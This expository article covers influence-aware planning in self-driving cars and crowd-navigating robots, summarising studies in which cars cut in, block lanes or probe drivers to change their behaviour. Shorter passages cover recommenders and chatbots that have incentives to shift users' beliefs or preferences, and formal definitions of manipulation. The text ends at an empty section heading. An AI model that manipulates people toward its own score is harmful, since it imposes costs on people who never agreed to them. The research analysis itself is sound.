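# Influence-Aware Driving and Other AI Systems That Steer the People They Model

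## How a machine can plan around people who react to it

Influence-aware planning chooses a machine's actions by predicting how people will react to each one. Engineers have developed it mostly for self-driving cars and for robots that share a workspace with people. An influence-aware car might edge toward a gap in traffic because its software predicts that the driver behind the gap will slow down and make room. Recommender systems, which select the posts or videos a person sees, and AI assistants such as chatbots can come to do something similar, sometimes without their designers intending it. They may change a person's beliefs or tastes as well as their next action. A lane change shows the few basic parts that all these systems share.

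### Prediction, planning and scoring

A self-driving car is stuck behind a slow truck on a motorway and has to move one lane to the left. There is a gap in that lane, with a human driver coming up behind it. The car's software generates several possible movements: stay in its lane, speed up and merge ahead of the driver, slow down and merge behind, or drift toward the line and wait. For each one, it must predict where the other driver will be over the next few seconds, because a merge that is safe when the other car is thirty metres back would cause a crash if that car were alongside. The software then compares the movements, carries out the first fraction of a second of the best one, takes new sensor readings and starts again.

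The comparison uses a reward function, a rule that turns an outcome into a number. For a car, the number might rise with progress along the road and fall steeply with a collision. Engineers often describe the human driver with a reward function too. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh (2020) writes the driver's reward as a weighted sum, R = w · φ, where φ is a list of hand-chosen measurements, such as the distance to the road edge, the lane boundary and other cars, and w holds the weight that this driver gives to each. Because the weights aren't known in advance, Sadigh's group recorded people in a driving simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers the weights under which the drivers' choices would have been good ones.

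A reward function fitted in this way is one kind of human model, the part of the system that predicts what a person will do. Programmers can also write a human model by hand, using a simple rule such as "the driver yields if the car moves in front, and otherwise accelerates". Both kinds are tools for prediction, so using a weighted sum doesn't require believing that drivers compute one in their heads. The model also doesn't have to assume that people always choose well. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) uses one formula in which a course of action becomes exponentially more probable as its reward rises, so the modelled person usually chooses the better action but sometimes chooses a worse one.

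### Forecasts that leave out the car's own plan

Suppose the software forecasts that the driver in the left lane will hold a steady speed. This prediction is non-reactive because it stays the same whatever the software's own car does. The software can test a hundred ways of entering the gap, and the other driver will arrive at the same place at the same moment in all of them. If the gap is closing, nearly all of them fail. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) point out in *INTERACT* that such a forecast amounts to assuming that no one will react. A neural network trained on years of traffic can anticipate turns and braking far better than a straight line drawn through the last few positions, but it can still be non-reactive if the car's own next move is not among its inputs.

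In the studies that *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) reviews, the driver behind the gap may react by yielding, refusing to yield, speeding up, slowing down, or changing lanes too. A reactive prediction gives one forecast of that driver's action if the car moves over now and another if it waits. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) ask, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" They trained a network on 19 million logged scenes, equal to 18 years of continuous driving. In 95% of the training examples, they gave the network one vehicle's actual future path as an extra input while it predicted the others. With that input, the average error in the predicted positions fell by about 10%.

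The same network gives a measure of how much one driver's move matters to another. The more the forecast for the following driver changes when the network has the car's merge as an input, for example from cruising to braking, the more the merge matters. Tolstaya and colleagues compute this change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

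Results from any network that learns from logs call for some caution, because a merging car and the driver behind it adjust to each other. When a log shows a completed merge, the driver behind may have already begun to slow before it. The merging car's path then helps predict the other car's path partly because it reflects what that driver was doing anyway. The 10% is a gain in prediction and may overstate how much one driver actually influences another.

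How much reactive prediction helps a planner depends on the traffic. The INTERACT system builds five candidate manoeuvres from the map, predicts one set of reactions to each, and then adjusts each manoeuvre slightly, with a penalty for changes so large that the predicted reactions would no longer apply. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the system with the car's plan withheld from the predictor. On 30 simulated lane changes, the score fell by 4.36 points from 89.07, mainly because the car made less progress along its route. On a larger set of difficult scenes, chosen without regard to interaction, the score rose by only 0.14 points, which suggests that much difficult driving doesn't depend on how others react to the car.

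Most existing systems still predict first and plan second, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025). A review, *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), reports that cars drive more aggressively when their predictions depend on their own plans. In the lane change, this happens because software that expects the other driver to brake can score a tight merge as safe. An influence-aware planner can also choose the merge to make the other driver brake. If the software models the human as a driver maximising a reward, it has to solve for the driver's choice as part of solving for its own.

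### What counts as influence

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, offer a definition that fits this kind of planner. It concerns policies, a policy being a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. The robot begins with some policy, and the person has a baseline policy. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

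- it has a higher expected total reward for the robot than the old policy had;
- the person, when interacting with it, follows a policy different from their baseline.

In the paper's example, the car's objective is to keep a human driver at a safe speed. At first, the car plans to stay in the right lane while the driver speeds in the left. Under the new policy, the car merges into the driver's lane and the driver becomes defensive and slows down, which satisfies both conditions.

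In Sagheb and colleagues' sense, a robot influences a person when its policy changes the person's behavior and also raises the robot's reward. A driver who drifts a few centimetres away from a self-driving car doesn't meet this definition if the car gains nothing from it. Finding a shorter route may earn the car more reward, but that isn't influence either if nobody else drives differently. Read strictly, the two conditions need not be connected, since a policy could raise the reward for one reason and change the driver's behavior for another. The paper's informal wording adds that the change in the person's behavior is what helps the robot.

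The definition doesn't include the person's own reward, so it can cover influence that leaves the person either better or worse off. A driver who brakes hard to let a merging car in loses a few seconds and perhaps some composure. Dragan describes a robot arm that benefits the person, at least ergonomically, when it hands over an object such as a mug. People tend to grab a mug in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, even if they will have to twist an arm to set it down, so the robot holds the mug in a way that makes the comfortable grip also a good one for placing it on the shelf.

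The definition also needs a baseline, because "what the driver would otherwise have done" could mean with the car absent or with the car behaving as it did before. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) hold that any claim of influence has to specify what the influence is relative to. For their counterfactual baseline, they use a policy of inaction, comparing what happens to a person with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Inaction is easier to define for a chatbot than for a car, because a car that does nothing is still in the lane, where other drivers may react to it.

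### Actions, beliefs and preferences

A driver who brakes to let the car in has changed their action. After ten such meetings, the driver may expect the car to push in every time, which is a change of belief. The driver may also come to dislike the fast lane and avoid it even when it is empty, which would be a change of preference.

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues distinguish a person who only reacts from a person who learns. They represent what someone believes about a robot, or wants from a task, as an internal model that the person updates with each new observation. The robot's movements are among those observations, so they affect the internal model too. For example, someone steering a robot arm by remote control may at first expect it to respond instantly, then see it lag and revise that expectation. The researchers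 built a planner that accounts for this learning when choosing the arm's movements, and in a user study it helped people become better operators.

Unlike the other two kinds of change in their simplest forms, a change of preference alters the standard by which the person judges the outcome. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give a person a different reward function in each "cognitive state", so the same event can score badly before a change and well after it. A driver who had to brake can still resent it by the standards they held that morning, while someone whose tastes have shifted judges the system by the new tastes. This difference may or may not matter morally. The formalism does not clearly separate the kinds of change, since a cognitive state covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

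Behavior often doesn't show whether a person's beliefs or preferences have changed. A driver who starts leaving longer gaps may have learned something about automated cars or may have come to like more space, and a sensor records the same gap in both cases. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists the difficulty of cleanly separating preferences from beliefs among the unsolved problems in defining manipulation.

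### Effects and incentives

A machine can change what people do without gaining anything by it. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) cites a 2014 finding by Gouy and colleagues that human drivers keep shorter headways (smaller gaps to the vehicle ahead) after exposure to platoons of closely spaced vehicles. This change need not improve anything in the platoon's objective.

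A system has an influence incentive when changing a person's behavior, beliefs or preferences would raise its own score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for this, using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a recommender rewarded for clicks, one arrow runs from the choice of posts to the user's opinions and another from the opinions to the clicks. The opinions lie on a path from the system's decision to its reward, so an incentive to control them is possible. If opinions did not affect clicks, the posts might still change them just as much, but only as a side effect.

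The diagram shows where an incentive could exist. Whether it does exist depends on whether the expected reward would change if the decision altered the user's opinions while its other effects stayed the same. The lane change has the same kind of path, from the car's movement to the other driver's braking to the car's progress.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues explain that a system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never act on it, because it had too little data or training, or because training settled on a mediocre strategy. A randomly initialised system could also, in principle, manipulate someone by accident, without any incentive to do so.

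The formal definitions disagree about side effects. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define an incentive as present when every best-scoring policy changes how a person's reward function develops, compared with inaction. A side effect that no best-scoring policy avoids would meet this definition but not the one in *Agent Incentives*, which requires the change to be a means to the reward. Only the narrower definition matches choosing an action for the reaction it brings.

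### Why driving is a useful case

In driving, researchers can write down and measure every part of the problem. The car's state is its position, heading and speed, and its actions are steering and acceleration. The objective can be a one-line formula. In one experiment, Sagheb and colleagues gave a simulated car a reward equal to the negative of the human driver's speed, minus 10 points for a collision, so the car scored best by slowing the driver down without crashing. They modeled the human as a driver who responds to the car's path in whatever way earns the most points in a game that rewards progress and penalizes collisions. The driver reacted within seconds, and the researchers could measure whether the driver yielded and how far the driver traveled.

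A recommender is harder to study because its users' opinions can take far longer to change, no sensor records them, and outsiders can rarely monitor a deployed system without its owner's permission. The evidence from driving also has a weakness, since much of it comes from simulators. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* reports that relatively few studies examine how automated vehicles affect human drivers, and even fewer examine those effects during lane changes.

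## The freezing robot: planning as if people will not react

A robot that has to cross a busy room can fail by being too careful. In *Unfreezing the robot* (2010), Trautman and Krause describe software that forecasts where the people around a robot will go and then searches for a path that avoids them all. Once the crowd is dense enough, the software rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. Trautman and Krause call this the freezing robot problem. The planner is at fault, because people get through the same crowds and a path usually exists. Its forecasts don't account for how people will react to the robot. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study of robots navigating among people before 2010 had the robot predict people's movements first and then choose its action.

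### How uncertainty closes a gap

Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), gives the fullest account of the problem. A common forecasting method assumes that each person keeps walking at their current velocity, apart from small random accelerations. Each further step into the future adds uncertainty, with no new measurement to reduce it, so the region where the person might be grows the further ahead the software predicts.

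Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot, with their centres 3 metres apart. Each person is 0.5 metres wide, which leaves a 2.5-metre gap between them, and the robot is also 0.5 metres wide. The standard deviation of each person's predicted sideways position grows by 0.2 metres per second of forecast, and the software keeps the robot out of any space a person could occupy within two standard deviations of that prediction. Each person therefore blocks another 0.4 metres of the gap per second of forecast, so the usable width t seconds ahead is 2.5 − 0.8t metres.

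If the robot will meet the pair in one second, the forecast gap between them is 1.7 metres wide. At two seconds it is 0.9 metres, and the robot still fits. At three seconds it is only 0.1 metres, so the software finds no way through, even though the actual gap is five times the robot's width. With just these two people, the robot would hesitate and then go, because the forecast covers less time as they approach and the forecast gap widens again. In a crowd, somebody else is usually three seconds away, so the robot keeps waiting.

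### Why better forecasts don't cure it

One fix is to make the forecasts less uncertain. Some engineers built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others held the uncertainty at a small constant value, reasoning that the robot would soon have new measurements and could plan again. Both approaches work in a sparse crowd. In the example, a constant standard deviation of 0.1 metres would leave a gap of 2.1 metres no matter how far ahead the software predicted.

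If the same two people are shoulder to shoulder, with their centres 0.8 metres apart, the space between their bodies is 0.3 metres. That is 0.2 metres less than the robot needs, even with a forecast that is correct to the millimetre. The robot has to go around them, and in a packed room there may be no way around.

The general argument uses a cost, c, that adds up the length of the robot's path and penalties for collisions. An ordinary planner chooses the path with the lowest expected cost over all the ways the crowd might move. A planner with perfect foresight could choose the best path for the future that actually happens. Averaged over the possible futures, the second planner can't do worse:

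E[min c] ≤ min E[c]

In *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel use this lower bound to show that better forecasts aren't enough. As more people enter a fixed area, their paths fill it, and the cost is high even for the planner with perfect foresight. Better forecasts can bring an ordinary planner's cost closer to that bound but never below it.

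A "perfect" prediction here gives each person's exact path but assumes that path stays the same whatever the robot does. If the prediction also included the two people stepping apart for an approaching robot, the planner could find a way through. The planner lacks information about how people's movements depend on the robot's, and more precise predictions of each person separately would not provide it.

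### Letting everyone make room

Video of pedestrians shows what the separate forecasts leave out. In one scene that Trautman analyses, a group walks shoulder to shoulder until somebody approaches from the other direction, and then its members spread out to let that person pass. To capture this, Trautman and Krause developed interacting Gaussian processes, or IGP. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, which in this case are the paths that someone might walk. The method has four steps:

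1. The software gives each person a distribution over future paths, based on recorded walks and on that person's positions so far. If it knows the person's destination, it treats this as a measurement of where the path ends.
2. It gives the robot a distribution of the same kind, ending at the robot's own goal.
3. It multiplies all these distributions together, and then multiplies the result by an interaction term that makes a combination of paths less probable if any two of them come close at the same moment.
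4. It finds the most probable combination, moves the robot one step along its part of it, takes new measurements and starts again.

In symbols, with f_R for the robot's path, f for the paths of all the people and z for the observations, the joint distribution is

p(f_R, f | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f) · ∏ p(f_i | z_i)

The product runs over the people and the robot, and Z scales the total probability to 1. The interaction term ψ contains one factor for each pair at each time step, equal to 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between the pair at that step. The constant h sets the safety margin, and α sets the strength of the repulsion. Trautman chose values of α between 0.9 and 0.99. At α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two paths coincide, about 0.4 when they are h apart, and about 0.99 when they are 3h apart.

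This distribution is too complicated to compute exactly, so the software draws many sample paths for each person and for the robot, combines them, and weights each combination by ψ. For the pair walking shoulder to shoulder, some samples will have each person drifting 0.15 metres outwards, which widens the gap to 0.6 metres and lets the robot fit with 5 centimetres to spare on each side. This combination can get the most weight if such a drift is more probable than a long detour by the robot.

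Trautman considered a simpler remedy, forecasting the crowd's movements given the robot's path and assuming that everyone will give way. Trautman rejects it in the thesis because it treats the robot as able to control the crowd, and would produce "an obnoxious robot" and possibly a dangerous one. (The merging car in the next section plans in much this way.) IGP treats the robot as one more pedestrian, so it penalizes paths that force others far from their likely routes. Even so, the software picks the other people's paths along with the robot's, and then acts as if they will follow them. Trautman writes that the robot can "manipulate the responses of the agents" and so create space.

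### Tests on recorded and live crowds

The thesis first reports a test on eight minutes of video filmed from above a doorway at ETH Zurich. In each of 10 runs, Trautman took a pedestrian who had walked through a crowd and gave two planners the same start and destination. One planner used IGP, and the other used separate forecasts. Average path length was 378 pixels for the pedestrians, 370 for IGP and 403 for separate forecasts. The planner with separate forecasts took the longer route in all 10 runs, but its paths were on average only about 9% longer than those from IGP. It also kept further from people, with an average closest approach of 28 pixels, compared with 23 for IGP. A person's shoulders are roughly 13 pixels wide in the video.

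The people in the video had already made room for the pedestrian, so the test shows that IGP anticipated openings people made for another human. It includes no case of people yielding to a robot.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues reported 488 runs in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. The customers had no instructions, though signs at the doors warned them about the robot. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, and the software planned around the five people most likely to collide with the robot. If the robot came within a metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and counted the run as unsafe. The thesis applies the same rule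 to walls.

| Method | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, several possible destinations per person | 126 | 80 (63%) |
| IGP, one destination per person | 89 | 25 (28%) |
| IGP, several possible destinations per person | 108 | 21 (19%) |
| Reactive planner: straight ahead, changing speed only | 80 | 0 |
| Human driver with a remote control | 85 | 0 |

The first two rows are the most informative comparison. The planner with separate forecasts had the better model of individuals, because it allowed for several destinations, but it was still unsafe more than twice as often as the basic version of IGP. Adding the better individual model to IGP lowered its unsafe rate from 28% to 19%, a difference that could be due to chance with this many runs.

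Freezing took two forms in the cafeteria. The reactive planner stayed safe by waiting, but it could not make progress through crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre. The planner with separate forecasts kept moving, but it crept along the walls to stay clear of everyone. The robot couldn't steer precisely enough for that, so the operator often had to stop it.

Trautman and colleagues also say that IGP with several destinations performed comparably to human drivers at densities near one person per square metre. This holds for travel time in completed runs, but above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners that steered around people were consistently unsafe, whereas the human drivers never needed an emergency stop. Trautman, who had developed the method, was the operator in every run and judged when to stop, so the difference in unsafe runs rests partly on one interested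 person's judgement. Trautman also walked within a few metres of the robot, which the researchers think probably affected the crowd.

### What the robot needs from other people

IGP's paths are shorter because it assumes people will make room. If only one of the two people in the example steps aside by 0.15 metres, the gap is 0.45 metres and the robot doesn't fit. In the cafeteria, people didn't always make room. Once there were more than 0.3 people per square metre, customers could barely see an early version of the robot, a low base with a camera and a laptop, so they couldn't move out of its way. The researchers then gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. On another occasion, a customer realised that the robot was turning on the spot to look for a clear path, and kept moving to stay in front of it.

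Trautman answers that as the robot approaches someone who isn't yielding, the evidence from that person's movements comes to outweigh its initial assumption, and it goes around them. According to the thesis, this happened in the cafeteria. But it works only if there is enough time and space to change course. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second can stop almost at once, while a car already committed to a gap at motorway speed may detect too late that the driver behind isn't braking.

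A designer can also plan without assuming that people will cooperate. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) studies planners that do this, either by forecasting people's motion or by assuming only limits on how people can move. The second kind plans for the worst case and needs no accurate forecast as long as the limits hold, but the dissertation acknowledges that such planning is a known cause of freezing in dense crowds. Some researchers deliberately leave people's reactions out of the forecast because a planner can't exploit reactions it doesn't predict.

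### Freezing in current driving planners

Papers on self-driving cars still cite the freezing robot problem. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) write in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* that planners which predict first and plan second "inevitably" suffer from it in dense merges, unprotected left turns and narrow passages. Distelzweig and colleagues, whose INTERACT system predicts a different reaction to each manoeuvre, cite the 2010 paper and repeat its claim that more accurate forecasting can't help.

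Their own measurements show a milder problem. In the lane-change test without the car's plan, the score for progress along the route fell by 6.12 points from 80.34. A separate check on whether the car was making progress stayed at 100, so the car was slower but did not freeze. When INTERACT used forecasts that extended each vehicle's current velocity, its overall score fell by 3.79 points to about 85. PDM-Closed, an established planner that also uses constant-velocity forecasts, scored 61.55 on the same lane changes. Most of the gap between the two systems must therefore come from something other than reactive prediction. One likely source is the range of manoeuvres, because PDM-Closed considers only paths along its current lane, while INTERACT also generates paths into neighbouring lanes.

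*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* supports this reading. In its experiments, several planners received the simulated traffic's actual responses instead of their own forecasts. On 80 difficult scenes, this lowered the score of one planner, DTPP, from 37.27 to 25.12. A correct forecast of how others will react helps little if the planner can't use it or has no good manoeuvre to choose.

The same paper explains that the other vehicles in these benchmarks follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a fixed rule that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. This rule makes a simulated driver brake for a car that has moved in front. Simulated pedestrians replay recorded movements and don't react. High scores therefore show that a planner can use cooperation when it is built into the simulator, but not how often real drivers would make room.

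Relying on predicted reactions can also reduce safety margins. Without INTERACT's penalty for straying from the original manoeuvre, the car's progress rose by 4 points on a set of difficult scenes. But its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points in those scenes and by 6.7 points in the lane changes.

Mustafa and colleagues object to forecasts conditioned on the car's plan for much the same reason that Trautman objected to planning as if everyone will give way to the robot. Their planner samples several possible reactions to each movement and estimates the risk of collision across them. It can then favour inching forward before the car commits itself, which reveals whether the other driver will yield. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses a confidence term to measure whether each nearby vehicle's observed motion fits the reactive forecast better than the original one. The car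 can then be more assertive with a driver who is already making room and more cautious with one who isn't.

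## The merging car that plans on the other driver braking

Trautman rejected the idea of planning as if people will give way to the robot, but Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues built an influence-aware driving planner on much the same idea in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). In a driving simulator, the car cut in front of people to slow them down and blocked lanes to make them move over.

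### A merge in numbers

A small numerical case, the merge example, shows what such a planner has to know. A car can enter a gap ahead of a human driver, or it can wait. The gap is safe only if the driver brakes. Merging gains the car 5 points if the driver brakes and costs it 100 if the driver doesn't, while waiting scores 0. If the driver brakes with probability p, merging has an expected value of

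5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100

The expected value of merging is positive when p is above 100/105, or about 0.952, so the car merges only if it estimates that braking is more than 20 times as likely as not braking. A non-reactive forecast that the driver will hold a steady speed sets p to 0. Merging is then worth −100, so the car waits even if the driver would have made room.

The driver loses 3 points for the delay and discomfort of braking. The car's score omits this loss, so the car would make the same choice if the driver lost 30 points. A later section covers planners that include the driver's loss. The car also has an influence incentive, because the driver's braking raises the car's score for merging from −100 to 5.

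The 2016 planner predicts the single response that is best for the driver according to its human model, and plans as if that response were certain, without assigning it a probability. In the merge example, the driver loses 3 points by braking and far more in a crash, so the planner predicts braking, in effect sets p, the probability of braking, to 1, and merges.

### Learning the driver's reward function

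The planner predicts the other driver's response using a reward function for that driver, which is a weighted sum of measurements. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral thesis that includes the merging study, adds two measurements to the distances from the road's edges, the lane and other cars: the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, and the car's alignment with the road. The measure of closeness to another car is a smooth bump, longer in the direction of travel than across it, so being just behind a car counts as more dangerous than being the same distance to one side.

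Inverse reinforcement learning then finds the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. If the driver tends to slow down to keep a distance from other cars, the closeness measure must have a large weight relative to speed. The version Sadigh used doesn't require perfect demonstrations, only that the recorded driving be better than small variations on it.

All the demonstrations came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. The weights therefore had to predict how other people would respond to a car that planned around their responses, a situation the demonstrator had never faced.

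### The driver's reply inside the car's plan

Sadigh first describes the meeting of the two cars as a game in which each side has a reward function and neither knows the other's. Solving that game exactly would take far too much computation, and it may have several solutions with no clear way to choose among them. Sadigh also argues that people don't work out such solutions in everyday tasks. The planner therefore uses a leader-follower game, in which the car commits to a plan and the driver gives the best reply to it. With u_R for the car's planned steering and acceleration, u_H for the driver's, and x for the current positions and speeds, the driver's reply is

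u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

and the car's plan is

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

The optimisation is nested because the software must solve the driver's problem to score each plan for the car. The software looks only a short time ahead and replans after every step.

In the first formula, the driver knows the car's whole plan, including movements the car hasn't made yet. Sadigh defends this by arguing that the plan covers so little time that a driver can extrapolate it from what the car is already doing. With this knowledge, the modelled driver in the merge example starts braking as soon as the car starts to move over, whereas a real driver might take another half second to be sure that the car is merging and not drifting.

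The leader-follower model also leaves out any attempt by the driver to influence the car. A real driver might accelerate to close the gap, expecting the car to give up, but the modelled driver takes the car's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it. Sadigh accepts that this model would fail in adversarial situations but expects it to be good enough for ordinary driving.

Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so the software can't score every possible plan. It starts from one plan and improves it by following the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as the plan changes:

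dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of the car's movement on its score, and the product that follows is the effect that passes through the driver. The hard part is ∂u_H*/∂u_R, the change in the driver's best reply. At the best reply, a small change in the driver's action no longer improves the driver's reward, so the derivative of R_H with respect to u_H is zero there. Differentiating that condition gives

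∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R]

Suppose a is how far the car has moved into the lane, b is how hard the driver brakes, and the driver's reward is ab − b². The ab term makes braking worth more as the car moves further in, and the −b² term makes harder braking increasingly unpleasant. The driver's best reply is b = a/2, which has slope 1/2. The formula gives the same slope without solving for the reply again. The second derivative with respect to b is −2 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the slope is −1/(−2) = 1/2.

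In this example, each unit the car moves over directly lowers its score by 1 point, and each unit of the driver's braking raises it by 4 points. If the software predicts half a unit of braking for each unit the car moves over, the gradient is −1 + 4 × ½ = 1, and the software moves the car further in. If it predicted that the driver wouldn't react, the gradient would be −1, and it would move the car back.

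This procedure finds the best plan near its starting plan, so it can miss a better one that is quite different. It ran in close to real time.

### Cutting in, blocking lanes and backing up

A poster by Sadigh and colleagues describes a simulated car that merged ahead of the human driver, though it was rewarded only for reaching its destination quickly. A car that treated the driver as a moving obstacle merged behind. The first car's influence on the driver came from an ordinary driving objective.

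Other behaviors came from rewards that named an effect on the driver. Sadigh began with a reward for driving fast and avoiding collisions, and then added one term at a time:

- With a penalty on the square of the driver's speed, the car pulled in front of the driver, whose best reply was to brake.
- With a reward for the driver's sideways position, a car ahead of the driver placed itself across two lanes, leaving the third as the way past.
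- With a reward for the driver crossing a junction first, the car backed up slightly, and the driver went ahead.

As the car backs up, the modelled driver's risk of collision falls, so going first becomes that driver's better choice. Nobody had programmed the car to back up as a signal.

Sadigh then tested these three effects on people. Ten participants, all with at least two years' driving experience, used a simulator with a top-down view, a steering wheel and pedals. Each situation had a control version, in which the car had the basic reward, and a version that added the extra term to that reward.

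| Intended effect | Result compared with the control version | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Lower squared speed | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver moves left or right | Position further left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001), as intended | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver crosses first | More drivers went first | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

These tests make chance an unlikely explanation, though they don't measure how much people slowed or moved. The participants' speeds changed in the direction the human model predicted, but not by the predicted amount. In a simulator, where a failed merge couldn't injure anyone, a model fitted to one driver was accurate enough to push ten other people in the intended direction.

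The user study tested only cars that were rewarded for changing the driver's behavior, so it shows that the planner could produce an effect its designers had specified. The evidence that a car will influence drivers just to arrive sooner comes from simulated drivers. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), which combines this work with a study of probing, reports that the planner was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle.

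Self-driving cars on the road still have trouble at junctions. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), a researcher named Barry describes them stopping at a four-way junction and taking a very long time to go. Sometimes they set off at the same moment as another car and have to stop again.

### Nudging a driver to see who is paying attention

The merging planner gave every driver the same weights, but someone looking at a phone may not brake at all. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues had the car move slightly into a driver's lane and use the reaction to estimate whether the driver was paying attention.

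The software has two human models. The attentive one comes from recorded driving, and the distracted one is a copy with less weight on avoiding collisions. The software keeps a belief b, which is a probability for each model, and updates it after every action: a model gains probability if it made the driver's action more likely than the other model did. The car's reward at each step is

r = H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) + λ · r_goal

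Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the two models are equally probable and zero when one has probability 1. The difference between the two entropies is the information gained. The last term is the ordinary driving reward, including collision avoidance, and the researchers set its weight λ by experiment.

Suppose the car starts with a 50:50 belief about whether the other driver is attentive or distracted, and a nudge makes an attentive driver slow down 90% of the time and a distracted driver 20% of the time. If the driver slows, the probability of "attentive" rises to 0.82. If the driver doesn't, it falls to 0.11. On average, the nudge reduces entropy from 1 bit to about 0.6. Staying in the lane leaves entropy at 1 bit because both kinds of driver behave alike, so the information term favours the nudge.

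But the information may not be enough to act on. Suppose that in the merge example attentive drivers always brake for a full merge and distracted drivers never do. After one successful nudge, p is only 0.82, so the car should still wait. If a second nudge makes the driver slow again, and the two reactions are independent, p rises to 0.953, which is barely enough to merge. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the driver's state is not the end goal and that balancing gathering information with using it remains a challenge.

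Eight people aged 21 to 26 took part in a test of the probing car in the same kind of simulator. Each participant drove attentively in some runs and played a game on a mobile phone in others. The car either probed or just updated its belief from whatever the driver happened to do. It could probe by edging into the driver's lane, braking in front of the driver, or inching into a junction.

Averaged across the probing and passive cars, the software put the probability of being attentive at 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing raised the estimate for attentive drivers and lowered it for distracted ones, both significantly (p < 0.0001). The car also adjusted to these estimates. With distracted drivers, it returned to its own lane or braked less sharply, and at the junction it stopped or even reversed.

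Probing can help the other driver too. In one simulation, the car had to find out whether a driver alongside wanted to move into its lane, so it slowed and shifted away to make room. A driver who wanted to merge then did so sooner, although the car was not rewarded for helping.

The researchers did not ask whether people minded being probed. Their model assumes that the driver's state stays fixed, though they note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive if probed. The thesis also reports cases in which the trade-off between safety and reaching a goal was badly set, and the car came dangerously close to the human's vehicle, collided with it or left the road.

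### Moving drivers to make room on the road

*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) used the nested optimisation for a public objective, increasing the number of vehicles a road can carry. Automated cars can follow one another closely in a platoon, but they need a longer gap behind a human-driven car. A lane therefore holds more vehicles when its automated cars are grouped together, but human drivers often separate them.

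Let L be the length of a car, h the normal gap, h′ the shorter gap between two automated cars, and α the share of cars in the lane that are automated. If the cars arrive in random order, the chance that an automated car is following another one is α², so the average car takes up

L + α²h′ + (1 − α²)h

If all the automated cars are together, nearly every one of them has the shorter gap, and the average becomes

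L + αh′ + (1 − α)h

If cars are 5 metres long, the gaps between them are either 30 or 10 metres, and half the cars are automated, the average length of lane each car takes up, including its gap, falls from 30 metres to 25. A kilometre of lane then holds 40 cars instead of about 33.

The automated cars try to group together by influencing the human drivers around them. Each one pairs with a single human driver and plans around that driver's best response to its actions, treating everyone else's movements as fixed. It might slow down in front of an impatient driver so that the driver changes lanes. A central controller coordinates the cars with simple messages. Researchers demonstrated the reordering in simulation.

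Their own bounds limit the gain from reordering. If cars arrive in random order, the best arrangement has at most one lane that mixes automated and human-driven cars. Once traffic is sorted this way, rearranging the cars within the mixed lane can raise the capacity of a three-lane road by at most 20%. That limit assumes that cars and platoon gaps take up no space, and it falls to about 6% with the lengths used above. Most of the gain comes from sorting the traffic into lanes, though this too involves getting human drivers to leave some lanes.

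The objective measures how many vehicles fit on the road. A driver who changes lanes because an automated car slowed down in front of them may benefit from freer traffic, but the capacity formula has no term for the burden the manoeuvre puts on that driver.

### How planners from 2025 and 2026 do it

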